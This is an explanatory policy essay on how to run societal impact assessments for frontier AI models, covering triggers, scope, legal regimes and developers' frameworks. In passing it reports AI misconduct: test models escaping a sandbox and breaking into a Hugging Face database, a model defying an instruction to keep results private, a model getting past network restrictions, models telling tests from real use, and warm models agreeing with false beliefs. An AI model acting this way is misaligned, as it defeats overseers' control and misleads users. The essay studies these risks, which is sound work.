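# Societal impact assessments for frontier AI: setting the scope, rating the risks and choosing the reviewers

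## What a societal impact assessment is and where the practice comes from

A societal impact assessment of an AI model is a documented process for identifying and rating the model's effects on people, groups and institutions. It informs a decision, usually about whether and how to release the model. Governments have required similar assessments since 1970, first for public projects that alter the environment and later for databases of personal information and software that helps officials make decisions. There is no settled procedure for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

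The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and offering unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as the more reliable versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A developer preparing to release such a model would have found no reason to delay if it had looked only at the benchmarks.

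The experiment counted wrong answers, but an assessment would have to work out how many people would end up worse off. Assessors would need to know how many users ask about symptoms, and how many act on the reply without seeing a doctor. They would also need to find out whether lonely or unwell people, who are the least likely to catch the errors, prefer the warmer version, and what happens to a rumour when a model agrees with it in a million private conversations. They would have to consider benefits too, since someone who would never mention a drinking problem to a colder system might mention it to this one. The developer would then have to decide whether to release the model as it is, release it with less warmth on medical topics, or wait.

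### The basic terms

An impact is any effect of the model on people, groups or institutions, good or bad. A harm is an impact that leaves someone worse off. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards.

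In the example, a late cancer diagnosis is a harm. The risk depends on how likely late diagnoses are and how bad they would be. A filter that routes questions about symptoms to a more cautious model is a safeguard, and the residual risk comes from the late diagnoses that the filter fails to prevent. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the filter as well as the model, because a safeguard that is documented but not in use doesn't reduce the risk.

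"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In EU law, it is a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm health, safety, security, rights or society. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for risks that arise when AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what a model can do. A slow loss of clinical skill among doctors who rely on a model would probably count under their usage, but would count in EU law only if it met the legal definition.

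An assessment also differs from an evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether investigators settle the scope beforehand. An evaluation has predetermined criteria, which lets researchers compare models. An assessment's scope can change as findings come in, and it leaves more room for interpretation. Reuel and colleagues add that researchers can make either kind comparable, so an open-ended inquiry need not be impressionistic. The warm models' benchmark scores came from evaluations, while suspecting that warmth itself might be a problem, before anyone had a test for it, is the sort of step that belongs to an assessment.

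Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any systematic study of a model's potential impacts. The narrower sense has the advantage of separating a source of evidence from the judgement that draws on it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) made a related distinction between studying a general-purpose model to learn its capabilities and limits and studying it to forecast its effects on society, including side effects on labour and the environment. It described such forecasting as a complex, interdisciplinary challenge. A model's high score on a medical exam is evidence of its capabilities, but only weak evidence of how it will affect society.

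### From environmental statements to algorithms

The practice has its roots in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, was the first US federal statute to use an impact statement, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Before a federal agency takes a major action significantly affecting "the quality of the human environment", the responsible official must write a detailed statement. It must cover the expected impact, the unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The official must also consult other affected agencies and make the statement public. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, had urged the Senate in 1969 to include an "action-forcing"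 mechanism, and the impact statement was the result. The statute requires agencies to study and publish the impacts, but courts have held that it does not oblige them to choose the greener option.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) grant that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation. They credit the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science. Neither of these claimed benefits shows that the process reduced environmental damage.

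Privacy assessments applied the same idea to information systems. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk processing of personal data. Reisman and colleagues saw two gaps in the DPIA process. Organisations did not have to share the result with the public, and the procedure had no built-in review by outside researchers.

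Their own proposal, written for the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, tried to fill those gaps for public agencies that use automated decision systems, such as predictive policing tools. It had five elements:

- an agency assesses its existing and planned systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias across affected communities;
- it sets up a process for outside researchers to discover and track impacts over time;
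- it publishes its definition of an automated decision system, its list of systems and its assessments before it acquires a new one;
- it invites public comment;
- the government gives affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

They wanted the duty to apply regardless of how a system was acquired. The data company Palantir had given the New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been.

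Canada made impact assessments an administrative routine through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Departments must complete a questionnaire for systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this means any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, and then publish the final results. The version in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and yields one of four impact levels. By 2021, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*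 described such assessments as gaining momentum among policy makers and in company boardrooms.

EU law then extended the duty from personal data to platforms and AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large platforms and search engines assess the systemic risks of their services and undergo audits. The AI Act requires certain organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, and it sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

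The most direct attempt at a common procedure is ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI system impact assessment. ISO and IEC, which jointly write standards for information technology, published it in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard offers guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, and recommends assessing them throughout their life, from design to monitoring after release. The final draft of January 2025 defined the assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

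The published standard has two main parts, one on process and one on documentation. The process part runs from timing and scope, through responsibilities and thresholds for sensitive uses, to approval and monitoring. The documentation part lists what to record: the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the places and languages in which it will operate, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and the ways it could fail or be misused. ISO/IEC also included an example template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. A developer could adopt much of the process part immediately, but the documentation part is harder to apply to a frontier model.

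### Why a frontier model fits these forms badly

Most of these forms have a field near the top for the system's purpose. Canada's questionnaire has a section on the administrative decision, and the ISO/IEC list has entries for purpose and intended uses. The purpose of a chat model that writes code, drafts complaints to landlords and keeps people company can't be stated briefly enough to be useful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made this point early about foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. It argued that societal impact is difficult to grasp even for a system with a well-specified purpose, and harder for a foundation model because it is an "intermediary asset" that acquires its purposes later.

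The same problem affects the other boxes. The final ISO/IEC draft defined an intended use as one the system is designed for, and an unintended use as one it is not designed for. That distinction is of little use when a system is designed for nearly everything. A developer can also prohibit some uses, and the draft calls a use restricted if laws, company policies or contracts constrain it. But a list of banned uses does little to show how the permitted ones will affect people, and the warm model could give its bad medical advice in a permitted conversation.

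Other firms also build on the model. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that such models are "invisible yet pervasive" because they are built into many thousands of products, where their harms are hard to see and even harder to trace. A hospital's triage assistant and a school's tutoring app may run on the same model without their users knowing it. Bengio and colleagues add that a fault in a shared model can spread to every application that depends on it, while responsibility is shared among developers, application builders, deployers and users.

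Firms that deploy a model know what they use it for, which is a reason to have them do the assessing. Reuel and colleagues note that downstream systems need evaluations specific to their context, and that base developers often lack the knowledge to carry them out. But some effects show up only in the aggregate. If a hundred products share one model and all favor the same side of a contested question, each firm can complete an honest assessment of its own product and none of them will see the pattern. The model's developer is better placed to look for it, though developers will not always have access to what happens inside their customers' products.

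The people affected are also hard to identify. A new road affects neighbours, who can attend a hearing, and a benefits system affects its claimants. A chat model also affects people who never use it, such as the relatives of a user who takes bad medical advice. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a change in people's behaviour is a short-term adjustment to a new tool or a lasting shift, which matters most for children who are still forming their habits. Assessors who finish their work on release day can only guess which it will be.

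Unlike a dam, which mostly stays as built, an AI model may change after release. Its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. If the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, anyone with the means can modify it. In the final draft of its standard, ISO/IEC advised organisations to consider reassessment whenever the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance or its surroundings change, and to finish the work before making the change that prompted it. Taken literally, this would mean assessing a frequently updated product almost continuously.

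Better testing before release narrows these gaps but does not close them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in a medical setting in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### Where the work happens now

Developers usually spread societal impact assessment across several kinds of publication rather than publishing a single document under that name. Safety frameworks set out how a company will manage risks, mostly catastrophic ones, as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. System cards report the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Usage policies list what customers may not do with it. Research papers and blog posts cover some other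 topics, such as how people use the model and how it affects their work, when a team at the company studies them.

A reader who wants to know how a release affected people therefore has to combine information from separate sources, and some of it is often missing. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 183 later sources, most of them from outside parties. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on environmental impact and bias. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but only a developer can report with authority on where its data came from or who moderated it. In interviews,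 developers indicated that they tend to give such disclosures low priority unless they help adoption or a regulator requires them.

Even this study does not cover effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which depend on deployment. Reuel and colleagues restricted it to properties of the model that a developer can often examine without knowing the application, so the gaps they found are in the part of the subject that is easier to assess.

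The scope of official reviews has changed too. In 2024, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* criticized international policy on "frontier AI" for narrowing to technical safety and turning away from the full range of hazards. Bengio and colleagues have since limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that emerge at the frontier of capability, leaving out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. They reason that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This is sensible, but it means others have to cover the risks the report leaves out.

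### The order of the task

An assessment of a frontier model can still follow the sequence that the older procedures share, provided that whoever runs it expects to go back a step when the evidence demands it. For the warmer chat model the steps would be these:

1. **Trigger.** The developer decides whether a change of tone is large enough to need an assessment, and whether to assess the model, the chat product or both.
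2. **Scope.** It chooses which impacts to examine and whose. Medical advice is an obvious candidate, emotional dependence a less obvious one.
3. **Evidence.** It gathers test results, studies of real use and accounts from the people affected, and notes what it could not find out.
4. **Rating.** It judges how likely and how severe each harm is, before safeguards and after them.
5. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to delay the release compares the residual risk with a rule that the company wrote down beforehand.
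6. **Review.** Outsiders check the work, and the developer returns to it once people have been using the model for a while.

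## Deciding when to assess, and whether to assess a model, a product or a company

Before anyone gathers evidence, the developer of the warmer chat model needs to choose a trigger, the event that obliges it to start an assessment, and an object, the thing the assessors will examine. A poor choice of either can leave the problem undetected. If only a gain in capability triggers an assessment, nobody will assess a change of tone, since the warm version scored about as well as the old one on benchmarks. Assessors who look only at the bare model may never see the instructions and memory features that shape what users of the chat product get.

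### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Choices about purpose and data that are still cheap to change | Nearly all effects, because there is no model to test |
| Internal use | Harm from models that the public never sees | Effects that need a large public |
| Public release | Problems in the finished product, while the developer can still delay it | Earlier harm, and whatever users do later |
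| Major change | New tools, new kinds of user, retraining | Slow drift, and changes that nobody classed as major |
| Fixed calendar | Effects that build up over months of use | Harm that is over before the next date |
| Incident | Harms that nobody predicted | Harms too gradual to look like an incident |

Assessing a model at release suits most societal effects, because a model that nobody outside the company can use won't change how millions of people look for medical advice. But some harms come earlier. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a news article from July 2026, describes two incidents with OpenAI models that the public could not use. In one, models running without their usual guardrails escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other,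 an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on a public website. An assessment due at release would have started after the harm. Even one due when employees began everyday use might have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews cover whether a model can be contained and used safely, not how it will affect schools or newspapers. But a developer that already conducts them could assess societal impact at the same points.

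An assessment at release is also too early to detect some effects. If the junior doctors at a clinic become slightly worse at reading scans, nobody files an incident report, and the decline can happen without any update to the model. Only assessments at fixed intervals would make the developer look for it.

### What to put under assessment

Assessors who examine the model can find faults that every product built on it will inherit, but they will miss what each product adds. The warm model could be harmless in a tax helper but a serious problem in a companion app that remembers every conversation and attracts lonely teenagers.

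A product assessment covers the interface, the users and the safeguards actually in force. But an assessor who examines only one product can't tell whether a hundred others share its slant, and a model used only inside the company has no product to assess.

An assessment of the whole company covers internal use and the combined effect of several models. It also lets assessors check whether the company keeps making the same mistake. But it gives less detail on each product, so a report on a dozen products can be reassuring overall even when one of them is doing real damage.

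For the warmer chat model, the product is the natural thing to assess first, because tone affects people through their conversations with it. If the developer also sells the model to other firms, it should check whether the model is still warmer in their products. A company-wide assessment would come later, perhaps after the developer had made three of its assistants warmer and wanted to know whether people were relying on all of them.

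### What two developers have promised

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports come closest to assessing a company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of Anthropic's models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly deployed on that date, but includes an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. (High-stakes misalignment here means an AI system with access to sensitive assets carrying out sabotage.) At a minimum, this criterion covers any internal model that Anthropic is deploying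 for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Risk Reports do not accompany each new model. Anthropic fills the gap by promising a separate analysis of an individual model in two circumstances:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all the models for which it has publicly analysed risks related to chemical or biological weapons production, high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development;
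- within 30 days of determining that it has an internally deployed model that could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development, and that these significantly exceed the risks of all the models for which it has publicly analysed them.

The 30 days for an internal model run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day its staff began using the model, so a slow determination would delay the analysis without breaking the rule. A change made the day after a coverage date could also wait about seven months for the next report, because the current report can take up to 30 days to appear and the next one up to six months more. The policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A warmer version of Claude, Anthropic's model, would appear in the next Risk Report because it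 was public, but these rules would not require anyone to study its medical advice.

Anthropic originally committed to running evaluations every three months. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late and that the extra time produced better evaluations. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. It said the three-month interval had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of comprehensive testing and better methods. This explanation is plausible, although a company has an interest in finding that it should report less often. Studies of how people are affected take longer than capability tests, so a short interval would probably constrain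 them more.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, starts from the individual model. It applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight mechanisms. OpenAI documents its assessment in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will carry out a new assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

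OpenAI also follows a schedule, though a weaker one than Anthropic's. Every six months it decides whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. It may run lighter evaluations between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model.

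Under these rules, a change of tone probably wouldn't trigger an assessment, because it doesn't change the model's capabilities. The examples about use and integrations are more promising because they depend on risk, but they would apply only if someone already suspected that a warmer tone was risky.

OpenAI's older scheme uses capability as the trigger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment once a system reaches "High" capability in a tracked area such as cybersecurity, and also earlier if it reaches "Critical". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

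### What European law requires

Pavlidis (2026) contrasts the AI Act, which brings fundamental rights into the whole life cycle of an AI system, with earlier EU laws that cover specific areas such as data protection and content moderation. But the earlier laws have more developed rules on when an assessment is required.

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the trigger for a DPIA is a likely high risk to people's rights and freedoms. That leaves "high risk" to interpret, so European data protection regulators issued guidelines with nine criteria:

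- evaluating or scoring people;
- making automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- monitoring people systematically;
- handling sensitive data;
- processing on a large scale;
- matching or combining datasets;
- dealing with vulnerable people;
- using new technology in an innovative way;
- preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract.

The guidelines treat two criteria as enough in most cases. A popular chat product whose users discuss their illnesses seems to meet at least three: sensitive data, large scale and new technology. Article 35 also requires a review at least when the risk changes, including in ways that the developers' capability tests miss. If people confide more in a warmer model, the company will hold more information about their health, so the risk will have changed even though the model is no more capable. Article 35 largely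 leaves out harms that have little to do with personal data, such as the spread of a false rumour.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires covered services to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and also before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission designates the covered services, using a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, so a service can't declare itself too small. But the company still judges which new functions are likely to have a critical impact.

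The EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires some deployers to assess their use of a high-risk system before that use begins. The duty covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on a frontier model must therefore assess the tool. The article places no such duty on the firm that made the model, or on an ordinary private employer that uses AI to sift job applications, even though the Act classes that use as high-risk.

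Nobody has to comply with Article 27 of the AI Act yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty in July. Obligations for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 27 is in Section 3. The omnibus also contains "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

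### When the assessed party decides whether it is covered

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example of an assessment trigger that outsiders cannot check. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules limit this to employers that rely solely on the tool's output, weigh it more than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

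In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the results in the autumn of 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job-site profiles. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

About 95% of employers had no audit online, but Wright and colleagues don't conclude that they were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool of this kind, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The public can't tell which, a situation they call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped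 using them for New York jobs. That would be a success if the tools were biased, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they were.

The published audits don't reveal much about the wider market either. They contained 386 impact ratios, each comparing the rate at which a tool favoured one group with the rate for the most favoured group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is believable because ignoring the city's law costs at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, while publishing an audit with bad results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

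The study was limited because its sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected a larger set of 116 public audits issued up to early November 2024, but they described extensive difficulties in identifying them.

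The state comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Across 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential breaches, but they suggest that some of the employers the students found silent were hiding something. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

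The city has the same difficulty with its own departments, since it relies on them to report which AI tools they use, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Frontier developers have kept similar discretion. Phrases such as "we determine", "significantly more capable" and "materially changed" let the company decide whether its own trigger has been met. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Unlike in New York, a reader can notice if a public model is missing, because Anthropic's reports must include all of them. But outsiders can't tell whether the reports omit an internal model or an analysis that the company decided wasn't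 required.

Some discretion is unavoidable, because no list of criteria will anticipate every unusual product. A good rule can still rely on facts outsiders can see, such as a release, a new feature or the number of users, and require the company to explain in writing whenever it decides no assessment is due.

### One release in many small pieces

A trigger based on major changes can also fail if a developer makes a large change in small steps. Suppose the chat model's developer requires an assessment whenever an update raises the error rate on medical questions by five percentage points or more. The developer then makes the model warmer over six monthly updates, each of which raises the error rate by two points. No single update triggers an assessment, but the error rate ends up 12 points higher.

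This may not be deliberate, since developers often ship software in small updates. The mistake is to compare each version with the one just before it. If the developer had compared each version with the last one it assessed, the third update would have triggered an assessment because the difference would have been six points.

Anthropic's condition for public models compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, so a string of small releases without any analysis would not move the baseline. Its 2024 rule instead counted accumulated improvements. OpenAI's six-monthly check also covers the period since the last update of the Model Report. Its exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model is sound only if the new model is compared with one that has had a full assessment. Otherwise a company could exempt a long chain of models, each about as safe as the one before.

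Orrick reports that high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the new EU requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a significant change to the design ends the exemption. A provider that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to make several modest changes and argue that none of them is significant.

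Changes can also add up across teams. One team gives the chat product memory, another adds voice and a third makes the tone warmer. Each team can honestly report its change as minor, but together the changes turn the product into a companion. Whoever decides whether to assess should therefore look at everything that all the teams have changed since the last assessment.

### A rule a developer could use

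None of these schemes would do on its own, but a developer could borrow from all of them. It would start a full assessment when any of these happens:

- it is about to give employees a new model for practical work, or release one to the public;
- it plans to give a product new tools, a longer memory, a new group of users such as children, or a part in a new kind of decision;
- a measure it tracks has moved past a preset margin since the last full assessment, counting every update in between;
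- six months have passed since the last full assessment;
- an incident or credible outside research contradicts what the last assessment concluded.

A developer should assess each new model and the main products that will run on it. When one product changes, the developer should assess that product. Once a year, it should assess the company as a whole, including internal use and effects that several products share. Before training begins, a short review of the model's purpose and data is enough, along with a check on the environments in which the developer will test the model.

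For every update that does not lead to an assessment, someone outside the product team should record what changed and why no assessment was due. The company should publish the number of these records and let outside reviewers read them. If New York had required this of employers, the students would have found an answer from all 391, though some would have been wrong, instead of finding none from several hundred of them.

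The records take little time. A product updated every two weeks would need 26 a year, or 13 working days at half a day each. Full assessments take far more work, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval is a warning that teams will cut corners if assessments come too often. Six months is a guess at a workable compromise. OpenAI acknowledges that its stage-by-stage requirements slow down releases, which also delays any benefits a model would bring.

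Responding to incidents can also delay a company's work. After a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Monitoring for such events also takes extra computing, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts at an estimated 20% on top of the computing that OpenAI monitors. Noticing social harms would need different tools, such as user surveys and a way for doctors or teachers to report what they see, and nobody has published a comparable figure for those.

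The rule also needs an exception for repairs. If the warm model is telling people to ignore chest pain, the developer should fix it the same day and assess the fix later. A company could abuse this by calling every update a repair, so it should have to finish the assessment within 30 days or withdraw the change.

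## Choosing which impacts are in scope

Assessors can't study all of a model's effects, so they have to choose which ones to examine. An effect they leave out will probably be missing from the rating and the release decision too. Outsiders find the choice hard to check because few reports list what their writers decided not to examine. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is easier to follow than most. Within two and a half years, the company put persuasion on its list of serious risks, took it off and put it back, and it published a document each time.

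### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and returned

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) chose four categories of catastrophic risk to track in the first version of its Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. It worried that a model could produce, at almost no cost, persuasion that normally takes a skilled person a lot of effort. The framework rated persuasion on four levels. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one matched ordinary human writing or conversation. A "high" model would rival a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, while a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, so a high score for persuasion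 alone at that point would have blocked a release.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category in April 2025. Under this version, the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of five criteria:

- **plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm;
- **measurable:** tests exist, or the company could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm;
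- **severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
- **net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- **instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph, saying that the framework was for harms of a defined severity and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where content came from. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations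 of misuse.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Its reference to severe harm suggests severity, since a stolen election need not kill anyone and the damage is hard to value in dollars. Whether persuasion meets the other criteria is debatable. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but that is a poor guide to whether persuasion would change a country's government. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but OpenAI also counts an old outcome as "net new" if it becomes possible at a new scale or cost, which was its worry in 2023. An election result is hard to reverse, while a gradual loss of trust in the news is neither sudden nor clearly beyond repair.

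The rest of the document suggests that the criteria alone may not explain the removal. OpenAI listed "research categories" for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It included nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, but left out persuasion. It also gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category, reasoning that a rapid acceleration in AI could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. One could make a similar case for tracking tools that can sway an electorate.

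In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its list of risks. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems seemed to be approaching them. Bogen's objection would hold even if OpenAI were right about persuasion, because a list of risks does little to bind a company that can shorten it whenever a model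 gets close to a threshold.

An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI. He thought the company's terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so a model that scores high for persuasion may benefit some users.

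The category returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the document to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU code is probably the reason for the change, because it requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes that a model commits largely on its own, and models that evade control.

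The return changed less in practice than the new heading suggests. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not set risk tiers for it, though it has for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It also believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to its position in 2025. But the 2026 framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, which a usage-policy ban on political campaigning does not.

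### What a severity floor leaves out

A severity floor is the minimum harm a risk must involve for a framework to count it. The 2025 framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 framework refers instead to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures follow California's law, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. They are becoming a common reference point. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says his team used similar numbers to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because they were already in certain frontier AI laws.

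"Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, so the financial part of the floor fell by a factor of at least 200. Many more societal harms might therefore qualify. The table applies both versions of the floor to some invented cases.

| Invented harm | OpenAI's 2025 criteria | OpenAI's 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a poison that kills 60 people | Excluded, because too few people die | Counted |
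| Scammers use a model to take $600 each from two million people | Excluded, because $1.2 billion is too little | Probably excluded, because there is no single incident |
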